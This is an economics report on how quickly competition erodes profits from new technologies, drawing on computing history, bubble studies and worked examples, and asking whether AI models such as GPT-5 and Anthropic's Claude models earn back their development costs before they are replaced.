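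Factories went through a similar change with electricity. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, describe how belts had carried power from a factory's central engine to each machine. Replacing this system with electric motors saved energy, but firms gained more by redesigning the factory, since machines no longer had to stand within reach of the belts. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026) list skill shortages and high adoption costs among the barriers that firms now face with AI.

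These studies measure output, so they don't show how much of the gain from computers remained as profit and how much competition passed on to customers.

### The productivity J-curve

Unrecorded investment also distorts the productivity figures for whole industries and countries. In a 2021 article, Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson described this pattern and called it the productivity J-curve.

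A hypothetical firm has 100 employees who produce goods worth $10 million a year. For two years, ten of them write software and redesign the firm's procedures instead of making goods. Recorded output falls to $9 million a year, so measured productivity drops from $100,000 to $90,000 per employee. If statisticians valued the ten employees' new work at $1 million a year and counted it as output, measured productivity would not have fallen.

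In the third year all 100 employees return to making goods and, with the new procedures, produce $11.5 million worth. Measured productivity rises to $115,000 per employee. This measure now overstates the firm's productivity because it omits the $2 million asset that helped produce the increase. Over time, measured productivity dips and then rises above its starting point, tracing roughly a J shape.

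The dip is partly a measurement error, but the cost is real. The firm gave up $2 million of sales and then gained $1.5 million a year, so it broke even 16 months after the work ended and more than three years after the work began. In the meantime, its shareholders would have seen lower profits without knowing whether the new procedures would succeed.

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson applied the idea to the American economy. After allowing for unrecorded investment connected with computer hardware and software, they estimated that productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9 percent higher than official figures showed. They estimated this investment from companies' stock market values. If investors value a company at much more than its recorded assets, the difference may reflect skills and procedures that the accounts leave out. It may also reflect excessive optimism, as with Cisco's shares in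 2000, or profits from a lack of competition.

The J-curve can't be used to identify a good investment in advance, because a firm whose reorganisation will fail goes through the same initial dip as one whose reorganisation will succeed. Only the successful firm sees the later rise, and by then it has spent the money.

### Did computers make firms productive, or did productive firms buy computers?

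Large measured gains may also arise because well-managed firms buy more computers. Such a firm might produce 5 percent more than its competitors whatever equipment it used. If it also has more computers, some or all of that 5 percent will appear in a simple comparison as a gain from computers.

Brynjolfsson and Hitt (1994), in *Information Technology as a Factor of Production*, tested this by allowing each firm its own permanent level of productivity, so that the lasting advantages of better firms were not credited to computers. They found that such differences could account for as much as half of the gains that earlier studies had attributed to computers, but a significant effect remained. The 2003 study similarly accounts for permanent differences by comparing each firm with its own past.

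Neither method removes the effect of management that improves during the study. A new chief executive might buy computers, close a bad factory and hire better engineers in the same few years, and the estimated return on computers would include some of the gains from the other changes. Such changes are more likely over five to seven years than over one, so some of the larger long-run gain could come from better management in general. Companies may also buy computers because they are already growing and can afford them.

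In *Strength in Numbers*, Brynjolfsson, Hitt and Heekyung Kim measured one management practice directly by surveying 179 large listed companies about how far they based decisions on data. The companies that relied on data most had output and productivity 5 to 6 percent higher than their other investments and their use of information technology would predict. To test whether success had led companies to adopt the practice, the researchers used instrumental variables, a technique that relies on differences in adoption unrelated to how well a firm was already doing. The results suggested that success was not the cause, though the technique works only if those differences are in fact unrelated to performance.

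The study supports part of the objection, because management practices clearly affected what firms produced with the same amount of technology. But using data in this way also depends on having computers, so the gain can't be neatly divided between computers and management. A badly run firm that bought the same computers and changed nothing else should have expected much less than the average return.

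## How quickly competition removes profits from new technologies

A company that cuts its costs with a new machine keeps the saving as profit only until its competitors cut theirs too. Boulton & Watt's royalties, early railway fares and IBM's computer rents all eventually came under pressure, but at very different speeds. Economists have tried to measure that speed across many products and whole industries. Others have studied how investors usually fare when a new technology sets off a building boom.

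### Why idle capacity pulls prices down

Prices can fall a long way when equipment is expensive to build and cheap to run, as they did in the American rate wars, because owners are better off accepting any price above running cost than leaving the equipment idle. Such a fall can come soon after a shortage.

Suppose three companies each have a plant that can make 100 units a day. Each unit costs $10 to produce, and the owners need another $20 a unit to recover the cost of the plants. At $30, customers would buy 320 units a day, but the plants can make only 300, so customers bid the price up to $35. Each plant then earns $2,500 a day above its running costs, $500 more than the owners need.

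The extra profit attracts a fourth company. The industry can now make 400 units a day, but customers still want only 320 at $30. If the four companies split those sales equally, each sells 80 units and earns $1,600. A company that drops its price to $29 can sell all 100 units it can make and earn $1,900, so the others have to follow. The price keeps falling until customers buy all 400 units. If that happens at $18, each plant earns $800 a day, or 40 percent of what it needs. If lower prices attract few new customers, the price can fall almost to $10.

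At $18, each unit still sells for $8 more than it costs to make, so owners keep their plants open and the price stays low until demand grows or some plants wear out. Because computers wear out faster than railway lines, a glut of them ends sooner, but their owners also have less time to recover what they invested.

Several things can slow the fall in profits. Boulton & Watt had a patent, British railways had a near-monopoly of short journeys, and IBM had customers whose programs ran only on its machines.

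Scarce capacity also keeps prices high, but those high prices pay for new plants that end the scarcity. In the example, the first three owners each earn an extra $500 a day until the fourth plant opens, or $365,000 per plant if the fourth takes two years to build. Scarcity lasts longer when newcomers can't easily make the part that is in short supply. The supplier of that part then collects most of the extra profit, as Intel did in personal computers.

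### How soon rivals arrive

In *First-Mover Advantage and the Speed of Competitive Entry, 1887–1986* (2001), Rajshree Agarwal and Michael Gort measured the time from a new product's first commercial sale to the point when competitors began to enter in growing numbers. Across the 46 products they studied, the average fell from almost 33 years for products from around the start of the twentieth century to 3.4 years for those from 1967 to 1986. Agarwal and Gort linked the change to knowledge and skills moving more easily between firms.

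A shorter head start over rivals can make an investment lose money when it would once have been safe. For example, an investor might spend 100 and earn 15 a year until rivals arrive, after which the profit falls by 40 percent a year. With a head start of 33 years, the investor breaks even in under seven years and collects 495 before competition begins. With a head start of 3.4 years, the investor collects 51 before rivals arrive and at most another 38 afterwards, so the investment loses money even though its first three years are the same as in the other case.

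Rivals don't always end high profits, however. General Electric and RCA both entered the computer business and lost money while IBM's profits kept growing. The sample's forty-six products are also spread over a century, which leaves only a few for each period, so one or two unusually slow cases can change an average a lot. And the sample includes only products that eventually attracted competitors. Many others presumably had none because nobody wanted to buy them, so a long head start was worth nothing to their makers.

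### How much of the gain innovators keep

In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), the economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators as a group kept about 2.2 percent of the total value of their innovations as Schumpeterian profits, meaning what they earned from those innovations above a normal return on capital. Nearly all the rest went to their customers, mainly through lower prices.

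A simplified version of his model uses the same quantities as the break-even rule. Suppose an innovation saves the economy an amount *S* every year from now on. Discounted at a rate *r*, the saving is worth *S*/*r* today. The innovator at first keeps a share *a* of it, by charging more than the new, lower cost of production. Competition then shrinks the innovator's part at rate *d*, which makes it worth *aS*/(*r* + *d*). Dividing the second amount by the first gives:

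share kept = *a* × *r*/(*r* + *d*)

Nordhaus put the initial share at about 7 percent and the decay at about 20 percent a year. With a discount rate of 9 percent, the formula gives 0.07 × 0.09/0.29, or 2.2 percent. Other assumptions give other results:

| Initial share | Decay per year | Share kept in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 10% | 3.3% |
| 7% | 20% | 2.2% |
| 7% | 40% | 1.3% |
| 20% | 20% | 6.2% |
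| 100% | 20% | 31% |

In the last row, even an innovator who kept the whole saving at first would end up with less than a third of the saving's long-run value, because the profit shrinks while the saving continues.

Nordhaus used data on American non-farm businesses from 1948 to 2001. If innovators had kept much of what they saved, then whenever productivity grew quickly, prices would have fallen much less than costs and profits would have risen sharply. He found only a small effect of this kind. He used his own judgement to set the rate at which innovators' profits decay, and halving that rate raises the result by half, as the table shows.

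His comparison also sets innovators' profits against productivity gains from every source, including publicly funded research and ideas that firms had copied for free. No company could have collected a profit on the gains from those two sources. It treats every saving as permanent, too. If someone else would have come up with the same innovation ten years later, the first innovator contributed only ten years of savings. On that assumption, innovators' share rises from 2.2 to about 3.5 percent.

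Corrections of this size don't overturn Nordhaus's conclusion that customers gain far more than innovators. But the innovators' 2.2 percent share is an average that covers IBM as well as thousands of firms that earned nothing above a normal return. Even at that share, an innovation worth $10 billion to the economy would bring its creator $220 million above a normal return, which is excellent if the research cost $50 million. The owners of British railways received a much larger share, about 18 percent of the total gain in 1890, but that figure includes the normal return on their capital.

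Studies of company research find a smaller gap between the returns to innovators and the returns to society. *Kindleberger Cycles* (Morck 2021) surveys estimates that put the private return at 10 to 15 percent a year and the social return at well over 40 percent. An early study of agricultural innovations found a social return of 35 to 40 percent. A later study, which used changes in how American states taxed research, found 59 percent, and estimates for listed companies range from 60 to 80 percent. The gap is wide in pharmaceuticals and computers, but one study found little or none in general machinery.

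If the private and social gains last equally long, these figures imply that companies keep between an eighth and a third of the benefits of their research. These shares are higher than Nordhaus's result partly because they include the normal return and partly because they exclude productivity gains that didn't come from company research. Estimates of the social return have wide margins of error, but a private return of 10 to 15 percent is only a little above what investors might reasonably demand from a risky investment. On average, research has paid companies enough to keep doing it, without making most of them unusually profitable.

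Morck argues that financial manias can be useful because companies do too little research when it mostly benefits others, and investors in a mania fund some of what is missing. Nobody knows the future prices, quantities and probabilities needed to calculate the return on a radically new technology, so investors copy people who seem to know what they are doing, and each early success attracts more money. Many investors lose heavily in the crash, but the technology remains, as electricity grids did after 1929 and the internet did after 2000.

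The same rush of money helps explain why profits disappear so quickly, because it funds many competing companies at once. It also weakens Morck's case somewhat, because a high average social return doesn't show that the last project funded in a mania is worth its cost. In one set of estimates he cites, the social return on listed companies' research began falling in the mid-1990s, as large amounts of capital went into information technology.

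### What counts of booms and busts can show

In *Bubbles and Crashes*, Goldfarb and Kirsch studied 58 major innovations that appeared between 1850 and 1970, whether or not a boom had followed. If they had studied only famous crashes, they could not have known whether the features those cases shared were just as common where there was no boom. They give the example of racehorses. If every winner of the Triple Crown, a series of three American races, ate a lot of oats, that would be no reason to feed oats to other horses, because the losers may have eaten just as many.

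*Bubbles and Crashes*, by Brent Goldfarb and David Kirsch, identifies four conditions that make a bubble around a new technology more likely. The first is that nobody yet knows how companies will make money from the technology, or which ones will. The second is that investors can buy shares in "pure-play" firms, whose fortunes depend on that technology alone. The third is a persuasive story about the future that leads many people to make the same bet. The fourth is that large numbers of inexperienced investors can join in.

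The online toy shop eToys met all four conditions. In February 2000 investors valued it at $7.7 billion, 35 percent more than the established chain Toys "R" Us. Its 1999 sales were $30 million, about as much as Toys "R" Us took in a day. Its chief executive said it was losing money on purpose to build its brand, and many dot-com investors believed that a company that grew fast enough would become profitable later. eToys closed in March 2001.

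Goldfarb and Kirsch call a large rise and fall in prices a "boom and bust", and reserve "bubble" for cases in which prices no longer reflect what the companies will earn. Since nobody can observe what investors should have expected, they count a boom and bust as a bubble if it coincided with an influx of novice investors and with an identifiable story. But novices and stories are also two of their four causes of bubbles, so their finding that bubbles tend to involve novices is partly true by definition. Their more useful test is whether novices and stories also made a boom and bust more likely, because they define a boom and bust by prices alone. The evidence for this test is incomplete for older technologies. No complete record of share prices exists for the early telephone or steel industries, so they had to build some of their own price indices, and they relied on old newspapers as evidence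 of what investors believed.

William Gildea's sample is much larger. It covers nearly 800 technologies over three centuries and includes about 200 construction booms, three in four of which ended in a bust. Warren and Gildea's examples include British bicycle makers in the 1890s and American nuclear power in the 1970s. At most about 150 of the 800 technologies, or a fifth, can therefore have had a construction boom that ended in a bust. The three-in-four figure applies only to technologies that had already attracted a great deal of building.

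The share of booms that end in a bust depends heavily on how the researcher defines a boom, and Warren and Gildea don't say how large a rise counts as a boom or how large a fall counts as a bust. The share will also look too high if people are more likely to remember and record booms that ended in a crash. Suppose 300 booms took place and half of them ended in a bust. If historians recorded all 150 busts but only 50 of the other booms, a count of the records would put the share of busts at three in four.

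Samples made up only of important technologies make the average investment look better than it was, because they leave out the money investors put into technologies that came to nothing. Goldfarb and Kirsch, for example, chose their sample from research on long economic cycles, which covers innovations that scholars consider economically significant.

Gildea's 75 percent may also be less precise than the number of cases implies. If the 200 booms were unrelated, the margin of error would be about plus or minus 6 percentage points. But one financial crisis can end several booms at once, as happened in 1873 and 2000. If the 200 booms contain only as much information as 20 unrelated ones, the margin grows to about 19 points, and the true rate could be anywhere from about 56 to 94 percent.

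### Early buyers and late buyers

The Deutsche Bank Research Institute's *Long-Term Asset Return Study* gives a better idea of timing. According to Teleborsa's *Dalle ferrovie all'AI* (2026), the study tracks shares connected with 19 technologies over two centuries, from railways and the telegraph to smartphones and AI. The bank's researchers used AI tools to date the stages of each technology and analyse thousands of companies.

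Seven of the 19 technologies are in computing. The Italian news agency Radiocor reports that shares tied to them beat the rest of the market by 10 to 28 percent a year in the five years after each technology took off commercially. Their lead peaked after about 5.4 years, and by the tenth year they had typically lost about half of it.

If such shares beat the market by 20 percent a year for five years, someone who bought at the start has 2.49 times as much as an investor in the market. If half of that lead disappears over the next five years, the early buyer has 1.74 times as much, and has beaten the market by 5.7 percent a year over the decade. Someone who buys at the end of the fifth year does 30 percent worse than the market over those next five years. The two buyers' results differ even though they own the same companies and the technology may have spread steadily throughout.

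The asset manager Ninety One found a milder version of this pattern in its *Capital Market Assumptions April 2026* (2026). Shares in new technologies earned very strong returns in the first phase of adoption. Later they earned only about the long-run average for shares, which was still slightly better than the market at the time. Companies that depended on the old technology did badly, especially once more than half of users had switched. Early buyers did best in both studies, but late buyers did worse than the market only in the first.

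The bank dates AI's commercial takeoff to the launch of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. If AI followed the computing pattern exactly, its shares would peak relative to the market in the spring of 2028. But this forecast depends on the starting date. If the bank had chosen a date two years earlier, the typical peak would already have passed. Seven technologies are also a very small sample, and they overlap. The crash of 2000, for example, hit semiconductor, personal-computer and internet companies together.

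By the bank's measure, shares connected with AI made up about 37 percent of the value of the 100 largest American companies in 2025, and they still make up about 30 percent. Of the other technologies in the study, only railways ever had a larger share, at nearly 80 percent, in a much less developed economy. The record of technologies that made up a small part of the market may therefore be a poor guide to AI.

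These share-price studies don't directly measure how quickly competition reduces profits, because prices can also fall when a recession begins or lenders become cautious. 中金在线's *AI股大幅回撤逼近？* (2026), a Chinese report on the Deutsche Bank study, says such outside events usually set off the earlier shake-outs. Prices can even fall while profits rise, as they did for British railways between 1845 and 1847.

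If a share rises from 100 to 500 and then drops by 58 percent, the median fall in Gildea's busts, it ends at 210. Investors who bought at the top have lost more than half their money, but those who bought at 100 have still doubled theirs. Share-price studies also leave out most of a technology's users. A bank that gains from its computers is classified as a bank, so its gain does not appear in an index of computer shares.

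### Perez's sequence of crash and wide use

In *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002), the economist Carlota Perez identifies five technological revolutions since the late eighteenth century: early industrialisation, steam and railways, steel and heavy engineering, mass production, and information technology. She divides each into two periods, as HB Wealth's *Bubbles and Breakthroughs Part 4* (2026) summarises. Speculators pay for the infrastructure during "installation", which often ends in a major crash. The technology then spreads through the rest of the economy during "deployment".

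A crash can help a new technology spread, because people who buy bankrupt infrastructure cheaply can charge less for its use. "I have not seen a golden age happening without a crash," Perez told a columnist in a 2025 article carried by The Irish Times. She adds that society has to adapt, and said that earlier governments had set up competition authorities and welfare states before the benefits became widespread. Burnett stresses in *Understanding Technological Revolutions* that Perez expects the same structure to recur, but does not claim that each cycle lasts equally long or has a fixed outcome.

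The American railroads fit Perez's account well, since companies went on to build much more track after the crash of 1873. Steam engines fit it less well, because they spread through Cornwall without a stock-market mania in engine makers, and the mania Perez assigns to her first revolution was in canals. Crashes are common, so a historian who can choose which market's crash belongs to which technology will nearly always find one.

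Perez's dates are also flexible. In a 2009 article, *The double bubble at the turn of the century*, she treated the crash of 2000 and the financial crisis of 2008 as two parts of one turning point in the information-technology revolution. She regards AI as an extension of that revolution, which began in the 1970s, yet in the 2025 column she still placed AI in the installation phase. Her theory is compatible with a crash in AI shares, which can count as a late part of the turning point, and with no crash, since the start of deployment can be dated to after 2008. Investors therefore can't use it to predict which will happen.

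Five revolutions are also too few to test the sequence statistically. It remains a plausible account of how infrastructure can stay useful after the people who paid for it have lost their money. But it doesn't specify when the crash will come or how fast profits will fall, so it can't be used to calculate a payback time.

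## Whether an AI model earns back its cost before it is replaced

A weak British railway line could take 40 years to repay its cost because the track lasted at least that long. The developer of an AI model may have only a few months to recover its cost before customers switch to a better model. A model's tenure is the time it earns substantial revenue before a successor or rival displaces it.

A developer spends much of the money before the first sale. It pays researchers, buys data and runs experiments, many of which fail, and then carries out the final training run, the long computation that produces the model. Once the model is on sale, the developer also pays for inference, the computation that answers users. Revenue minus inference cost is the gross profit, and the model breaks even if:

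monthly gross profit × tenure in months ≥ development cost

Suppose a model costs $1.2 billion to develop, brings in $500 million a month and costs $300 million a month in inference. Its gross profit is $200 million a month, so it breaks even after six months. If a rival releases a better model after four months and the customers leave, the developer has recovered $800 million and lost $400 million. In practice, customers leave more gradually and old models often keep some of them, so this calculation is only a rough guide.

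### Amodei's case for profitable models at loss-making developers

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, argues that a developer can lose money every year even if all its models are profitable. He gave an illustration in an August 2025 interview, which Dubach, in *AI Models as Standalone P&Ls*, quotes. A developer spends $100 million on a model in 2023 and earns $200 million from it in 2024. In 2024 it also spends $1 billion on a successor, which earns $2 billion in 2025, when the next model costs $10 billion:

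| Year | Revenue from last year's model | Spending on next year's model | Developer's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | none | $0.1 billion | −$0.1 billion |
| 2024 | $0.2 billion | $1 billion | −$0.8 billion |
| 2025 | $2 billion | $10 billion | −$8 billion |

The first two models each brought in twice what they cost to train, yet the developer's loss grew every year because it was also paying for a much more expensive model that hadn't earned anything yet.

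This version leaves out the cost of inference. At a gross margin of 50 percent, the first model's $200 million of revenue would yield $100 million of gross profit, just covering its training cost. At 30 percent, it would lose $40 million. Amodei included inference in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. His example there is a model that costs $1 billion to train, earns $4 billion and needs $1 billion of inference, leaving a profit of $2 billion while the developer spends $10 billion on the next one. That profit depends on a gross margin of 75 percent.

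Amodei described two ways the growth in spending could end. In the first, models reach the largest practical size and training costs level off. If the $10 billion model in the table earns $20 billion in 2026 and its successor also costs $10 billion, the developer makes a $10 billion profit that year, more than its previous losses of $8.9 billion. In the second, models stop improving. If the $10 billion model brings in only $2 billion, as the previous model did, the developer loses $8 billion on it, while the first two models made a combined profit of only $1.1 billion. When spending rises tenfold with each model, the latest accounts for about 90 percent of total spending, so profits from earlier models can offset little of a loss on it.

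Patel objected that training the next model is part of the cost of staying in business. A developer that stopped would make a profit for perhaps two months, he said, and then lose its margin because it no longer had the best model. On this view, part of the $1 billion the developer spends in 2024 is upkeep, like a railway's spending on worn rails, because it protects existing revenue instead of adding to it. Amodei agreed that developers have to keep training new models, but he expects the cost of each to level off eventually, because computing capacity can't keep tripling every year when the economy grows far more slowly.

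It is unclear how much of a developer's spending is upkeep. If upkeep is a small share, the developer's losses are mostly an investment in growth. If it is most of the spending, treating each model as a separate business makes the industry look healthier than it is.

### The estimates for GPT-5

The best-documented test case is OpenAI's GPT-5 model. Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026) estimated its costs and revenue in *Can AI companies become profitable?*, a study for the research group Epoch AI in collaboration with the newsletter Exponential View. They published the study in January 2026 and raised their estimate of inference costs in March because of new information. This report uses the revised figures.

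OpenAI's finances are known only for the company as a whole, so Sevilla and colleagues treat everything OpenAI sold between GPT-5's release on 7 August 2025 and GPT-5.2's on 11 December as one product. OpenAI's monthly revenue first passed $1 billion in July and reached about $1.7 billion by the end of the year. Assuming steady growth between those points, they estimate that revenue averaged close to $1.5 billion a month, or about $6 billion over the four months.

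The estimate of inference costs starts from a press report that OpenAI had a gross margin of 33 percent in 2025. On revenue of $13.1 billion, that implies inference costs of about $8.8 billion. If these costs rose in step with revenue, they came to $4.1 billion during GPT-5's tenure. Subtracting this and $0.2 billion for other equipment from revenue over the same period leaves a gross profit of around $2 billion and a gross margin of about 30 percent, with an estimated 90 percent chance that the true margin was between 25 and 45 percent.

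Serving people who use ChatGPT for free took up 40 to 50 percent of OpenAI's inference spending in 2025. If this cost were counted as marketing, OpenAI's reported gross margin would be much higher, but the company would have no more money left.

Staff who ran the products cost about another $1 billion, sales and marketing $0.5 billion, and offices and administration $0.2 billion. After these costs, but before any spending on research, OpenAI roughly broke even. It also owed Microsoft about 20 percent of its revenue under an old agreement. Sevilla and colleagues left this out because they wanted to know whether a model made a profit, and the agreement determines who receives that profit.

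The cost of developing GPT-5 is harder to estimate. OpenAI spent about $15 billion on research and development in 2025, including $8.3 billion on compute and $4.6 billion on staff. Some of that work produced GPT-5, some went into later models, and some experiments led nowhere. As an illustration, Sevilla and colleagues counted only the spending between the release of an earlier model, o3, in April and the launch of GPT-5 in August, which came to about $5 billion, or two and a half times the gross profit.

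At $500 million of gross profit a month, GPT-5 would have needed ten months to earn back $5 billion. Google's Gemini 3 Pro arguably overtook it within three months, and OpenAI replaced it after four.

Amodei's argument applies when a model's gross profit covers its own development cost but not its successor's. GPT-5's gross profit covered neither, so the timing of OpenAI's spending doesn't fully explain its losses in this period. But GPT-5 is only one case, and a developer with a higher gross margin or cheaper research could have had a different result. Sevilla and colleagues add that an unprofitable model can still be a good investment if it attracts customers and helps the developer raise money for a more profitable one.

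### Shared research and longer tenure

Whether GPT-5 lost money depends partly on how much research it has to pay for and how long it stays on sale:

| Assumption | Gross profit | Research cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published estimate | $2.0 billion | $5.0 billion | −$3.0 billion |
| Gross margin of 45% | $2.7 billion | $5.0 billion | −$2.3 billion |
| Tenure of eight months | $4.0 billion | $5.0 billion | −$1.0 billion |
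| Later models pay for half the research | $2.0 billion | $2.5 billion | −$0.5 billion |
| Longer tenure and shared research | $4.0 billion | $2.5 billion | +$1.5 billion |

GPT-5 would be profitable if its research cost were shared with later models and its tenure were doubled, but neither change is enough alone. Sharing the cost is reasonable because OpenAI can use what it learned from GPT-5 in later models. By the same logic, though, GPT-5 should be charged for part of the research behind earlier models, such as o1, which probably helped OpenAI develop GPT-5's reasoning. Sevilla and colleagues assume that research spending grew 2.3-fold a year, which would put spending in the preceding four months at about $3.8 billion. If GPT-5 is charged for half of that and half of its own $5 billion, its research cost is $4.4 billion, and it still loses $2.4 billion.

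A longer tenure helps only if the developer doesn't use the extra time to spend more on research. The $5 billion is about $1.25 billion a month. If OpenAI kept spending at that rate and released a model every eight months instead of every four, each model would cost $10 billion and earn $4 billion, so the loss per model would double. If monthly spending and profit stay constant, a model earns back its cost only if gross profit covers research spending each month, however long its tenure. The developer's ordinary accounts already show whether it does.

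Sevilla and colleagues also ran the calculation with GPT-5.2 included. They estimated that it brought in another $2 billion of gross profit in its first three months, which raised the total to about $4 billion. But it probably took at least two more months of research, which raised the cost to more than $7 billion. Gross profit was about $700 million a month in February 2026, so closing the $3 billion gap would have taken a little over four more months at that rate, or less if sales kept growing.

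### A developer whose compute stops growing

A developer whose compute stayed constant could pay for its research with a gross margin of 50 percent. If it spends $10 billion a year on compute and uses half of it to serve customers, it brings in $10 billion of revenue at that margin. The $5 billion of gross profit pays for the other half of the compute, which the developer uses for experiments and training next year's model. It would need a somewhat higher margin to pay its staff as well.

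In general, a developer's revenue can cover its compute bill only if the share of the bill that goes to research is no larger than its gross margin. OpenAI didn't meet this condition in 2025. Sevilla and colleagues estimate that research took up nearly half of its compute spending, while its gross margin was only 33 percent. Its revenue of $13.1 billion fell about $4 billion short of its spending on inference and research compute, not counting staff costs.

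The calculation changes if demand for compute triples every year. Suppose the developer wants to use as much compute to develop each model as it will later use to serve that model's customers. It expects to need $15 billion of compute to serve customers next year, so it should spend $15 billion on development this year. That is one and a half times its entire compute budget:

| | Constant compute | Compute triples each year |
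|---|---|---|
| Serving this year's customers | $5 billion | $5 billion |
| Developing next year's model | $5 billion | $15 billion |
| Total compute | $10 billion | $20 billion |
| Revenue at a 50% gross margin | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| Result | $0 | −$10 billion |

In the next year, the developer spends $15 billion on inference and earns $30 billion in revenue. The gross profit of $15 billion equals the cost of developing the new model, so the model breaks even. But the developer also spends $45 billion on the model's successor that year and loses $30 billion overall. To fund such growth from its own revenue, the developer would need a gross margin of 75 percent, or 80 percent if its compute quadrupled each year.

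These growth rates are realistic. Josh You (2026) found in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that OpenAI's spending on compute triples each year and Anthropic's quadruples. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. If its current rate of about $40 billion a year quadrupled annually, it would reach $2.6 trillion in three years. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) argues that Anthropic and OpenAI may be able to grow quickly for a few years by taking a larger share of the world's AI compute, but that further growth would require an economic transformation.

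Slower growth would end the losses in the example, but it wouldn't recover them. At a gross margin of exactly 50 percent, a developer with constant compute spends all of each year's gross profit on the next model. Investors get back what they put in during the growth years only if the margin is higher or the developer needs less research.

A single developer also can't safely slow its training of new models while others continue, because its customers would leave for better models. If money ran out for the whole industry, nobody could train a much better model, so existing models would stay in use longer and could earn back more of their cost. The constant-compute argument is therefore a better reason to expect AI services to survive a funding crisis than to expect any particular developer to make money. Price competition might even eliminate the 50 percent margin across the whole industry.

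Amodei thinks losses also come from mistakes in forecasting demand, because developers have to order compute well in advance. In his example, a developer buys $100 billion of compute a year and plans to use half of it to serve customers who will pay $150 billion, leaving a profit of $50 billion. If customers want only half as much, revenue falls to $75 billion but the developer still owes $100 billion, so it loses $25 billion and has more compute for research than it planned. If demand is higher than expected, profit rises but there is less compute for research. Buying more compute at short notice can be expensive. Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 to a loss of $567 million in the third, when it spent $5 billion on short-term compute, according to Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026).

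### What the final training run costs

People often use "training cost" to mean only the final run, which can be a small part of what a developer spends on a model. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, released data on the company's models that developers usually keep secret, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He wrote that Anthropic had trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations each (Radar Digital, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, 2026). Some of those models were among the most capable in the world when they came out. The operation count includes reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which the model practises tasks and receives scores, according to a forum post (backslashN, *backslashN's Shortform*, 2026).

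If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2.50 an hour, training a model with 10^26 operations takes about 69 million chip-hours and costs roughly $170 million. Earlier models cost less. Willison (2025) quotes a statement from Anthropic that Claude Sonnet 3.7 cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and that future models would be much bigger.

At GPT-5's gross profit of $500 million a month, a $170 million training run would pay for itself in about ten days. If the final training run were the only cost to recover, almost any popular model would be profitable. But such a run would make up only about 3 percent of the $5 billion that Sevilla and colleagues charged to GPT-5, so whether a model earns back its cost depends almost entirely on how much other research is counted in that cost. That research should be counted because the developer couldn't have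 designed the final run without it.

The same comparison casts doubt on reading the $1 billion and $10 billion in Amodei's illustration as the costs of final runs, because they are far higher than what Anthropic seems to have spent on most of its 2026 models. They are plausible only as totals that include experiments and staff. Kaplan says that better algorithms have contributed more to recent progress than larger training runs have. But he still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all need so much of it, as *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology publication 机器之心, explains. Anthropic's rising compute bill is consistent with this.

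Kaplan's data also make it less clear what counts as one model. Anthropic released Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet between June 2024 and February 2025. Their scores on Anthropic's index of overall ability rose from 130 to 140.5, but all three had almost the same pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. Anthropic may have improved the same pretrained model three times. If so, it could spread the cost of pretraining over all three releases, though it would also have to count the cost of each round of improvement.

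New releases came even faster in 2026. On the same index, Fable 5 scored 169.9 in June, Fable 5.1 scored 174.6 in August and Opus 5.5 scored 177.4 in September. If Fable 5 and 5.1 count as separate models, the first was Anthropic's best for about two months and the second for about one. If they count as versions of one model, that model led for about three months, but the costs of both versions must be included. Combining the revenue of several versions with the cost of only one makes a model look more profitable than it was.

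Better algorithms reduce the cost of a new model, but they also let rivals match an existing one with less compute, so the existing model may be replaced sooner and have less time to earn back its cost. Developers benefit most if they can keep their methods secret for longer than it takes to earn back the cost of the research.

Other developers may also need more compute than Anthropic. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company believes it trains models more efficiently than its peers, though it can't see their data, according to the Chinese news site IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Kaplan's statement covers most of the year's Claude models, and someone replying to backslashN's post guessed that the largest ones used more than 10^26 operations. A run ten times as large would cost about $1.7 billion at the same prices. At GPT-5's rate of gross profit, the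 developer would need about three and a half months, most of GPT-5's tenure, to earn that back, and would still have to recover its spending on experiments and staff.

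## Prices and profits of AI developers

Sevilla and colleagues estimated that GPT-5's gross profit fell well short of its development cost. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic earned more gross profit than it spent on research. The company published its accounts in October 2026 in an S-1, the document a firm files with the American securities regulator before selling shares to the public, and added third-quarter figures in an amendment on 2 November. In *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*, Strauss and O'Reilly (2026) call the filing the first largely audited look at the finances of a leading AI company, although the 2026 figures are unaudited.

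### Anthropic's quarterly results

Anthropic's revenue was $4.6 billion in all of 2025 and slightly more in the first quarter of 2026. The table takes revenue and operating results from Rijo, and the second quarter's compute cost from Tully's *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (2026). The compute costs for the other two quarters follow from the growth rates that Strauss and O'Reilly report.

| 2026 | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
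|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.7 billion | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Compute | $3.4 billion | $5.6 billion | $9.8 billion |
| Other operating costs | $3.0 billion | $5.0 billion | $7.7 billion |
| Operating result | −$1.7 billion | +$1.0 billion | −$0.6 billion |
| Revenue per dollar of compute | $1.39 | $2.08 | $1.73 |

Anthropic made its first operating profit in the second quarter, when revenue rose 144 percent and compute costs rose 64 percent. The company usually orders compute 12 to 18 months ahead, so its costs barely rise when demand suddenly increases. It returned to a loss in the third quarter because it bought short-term compute at prices well above those in its long-term contracts. This short-term compute made up about half its compute bill.

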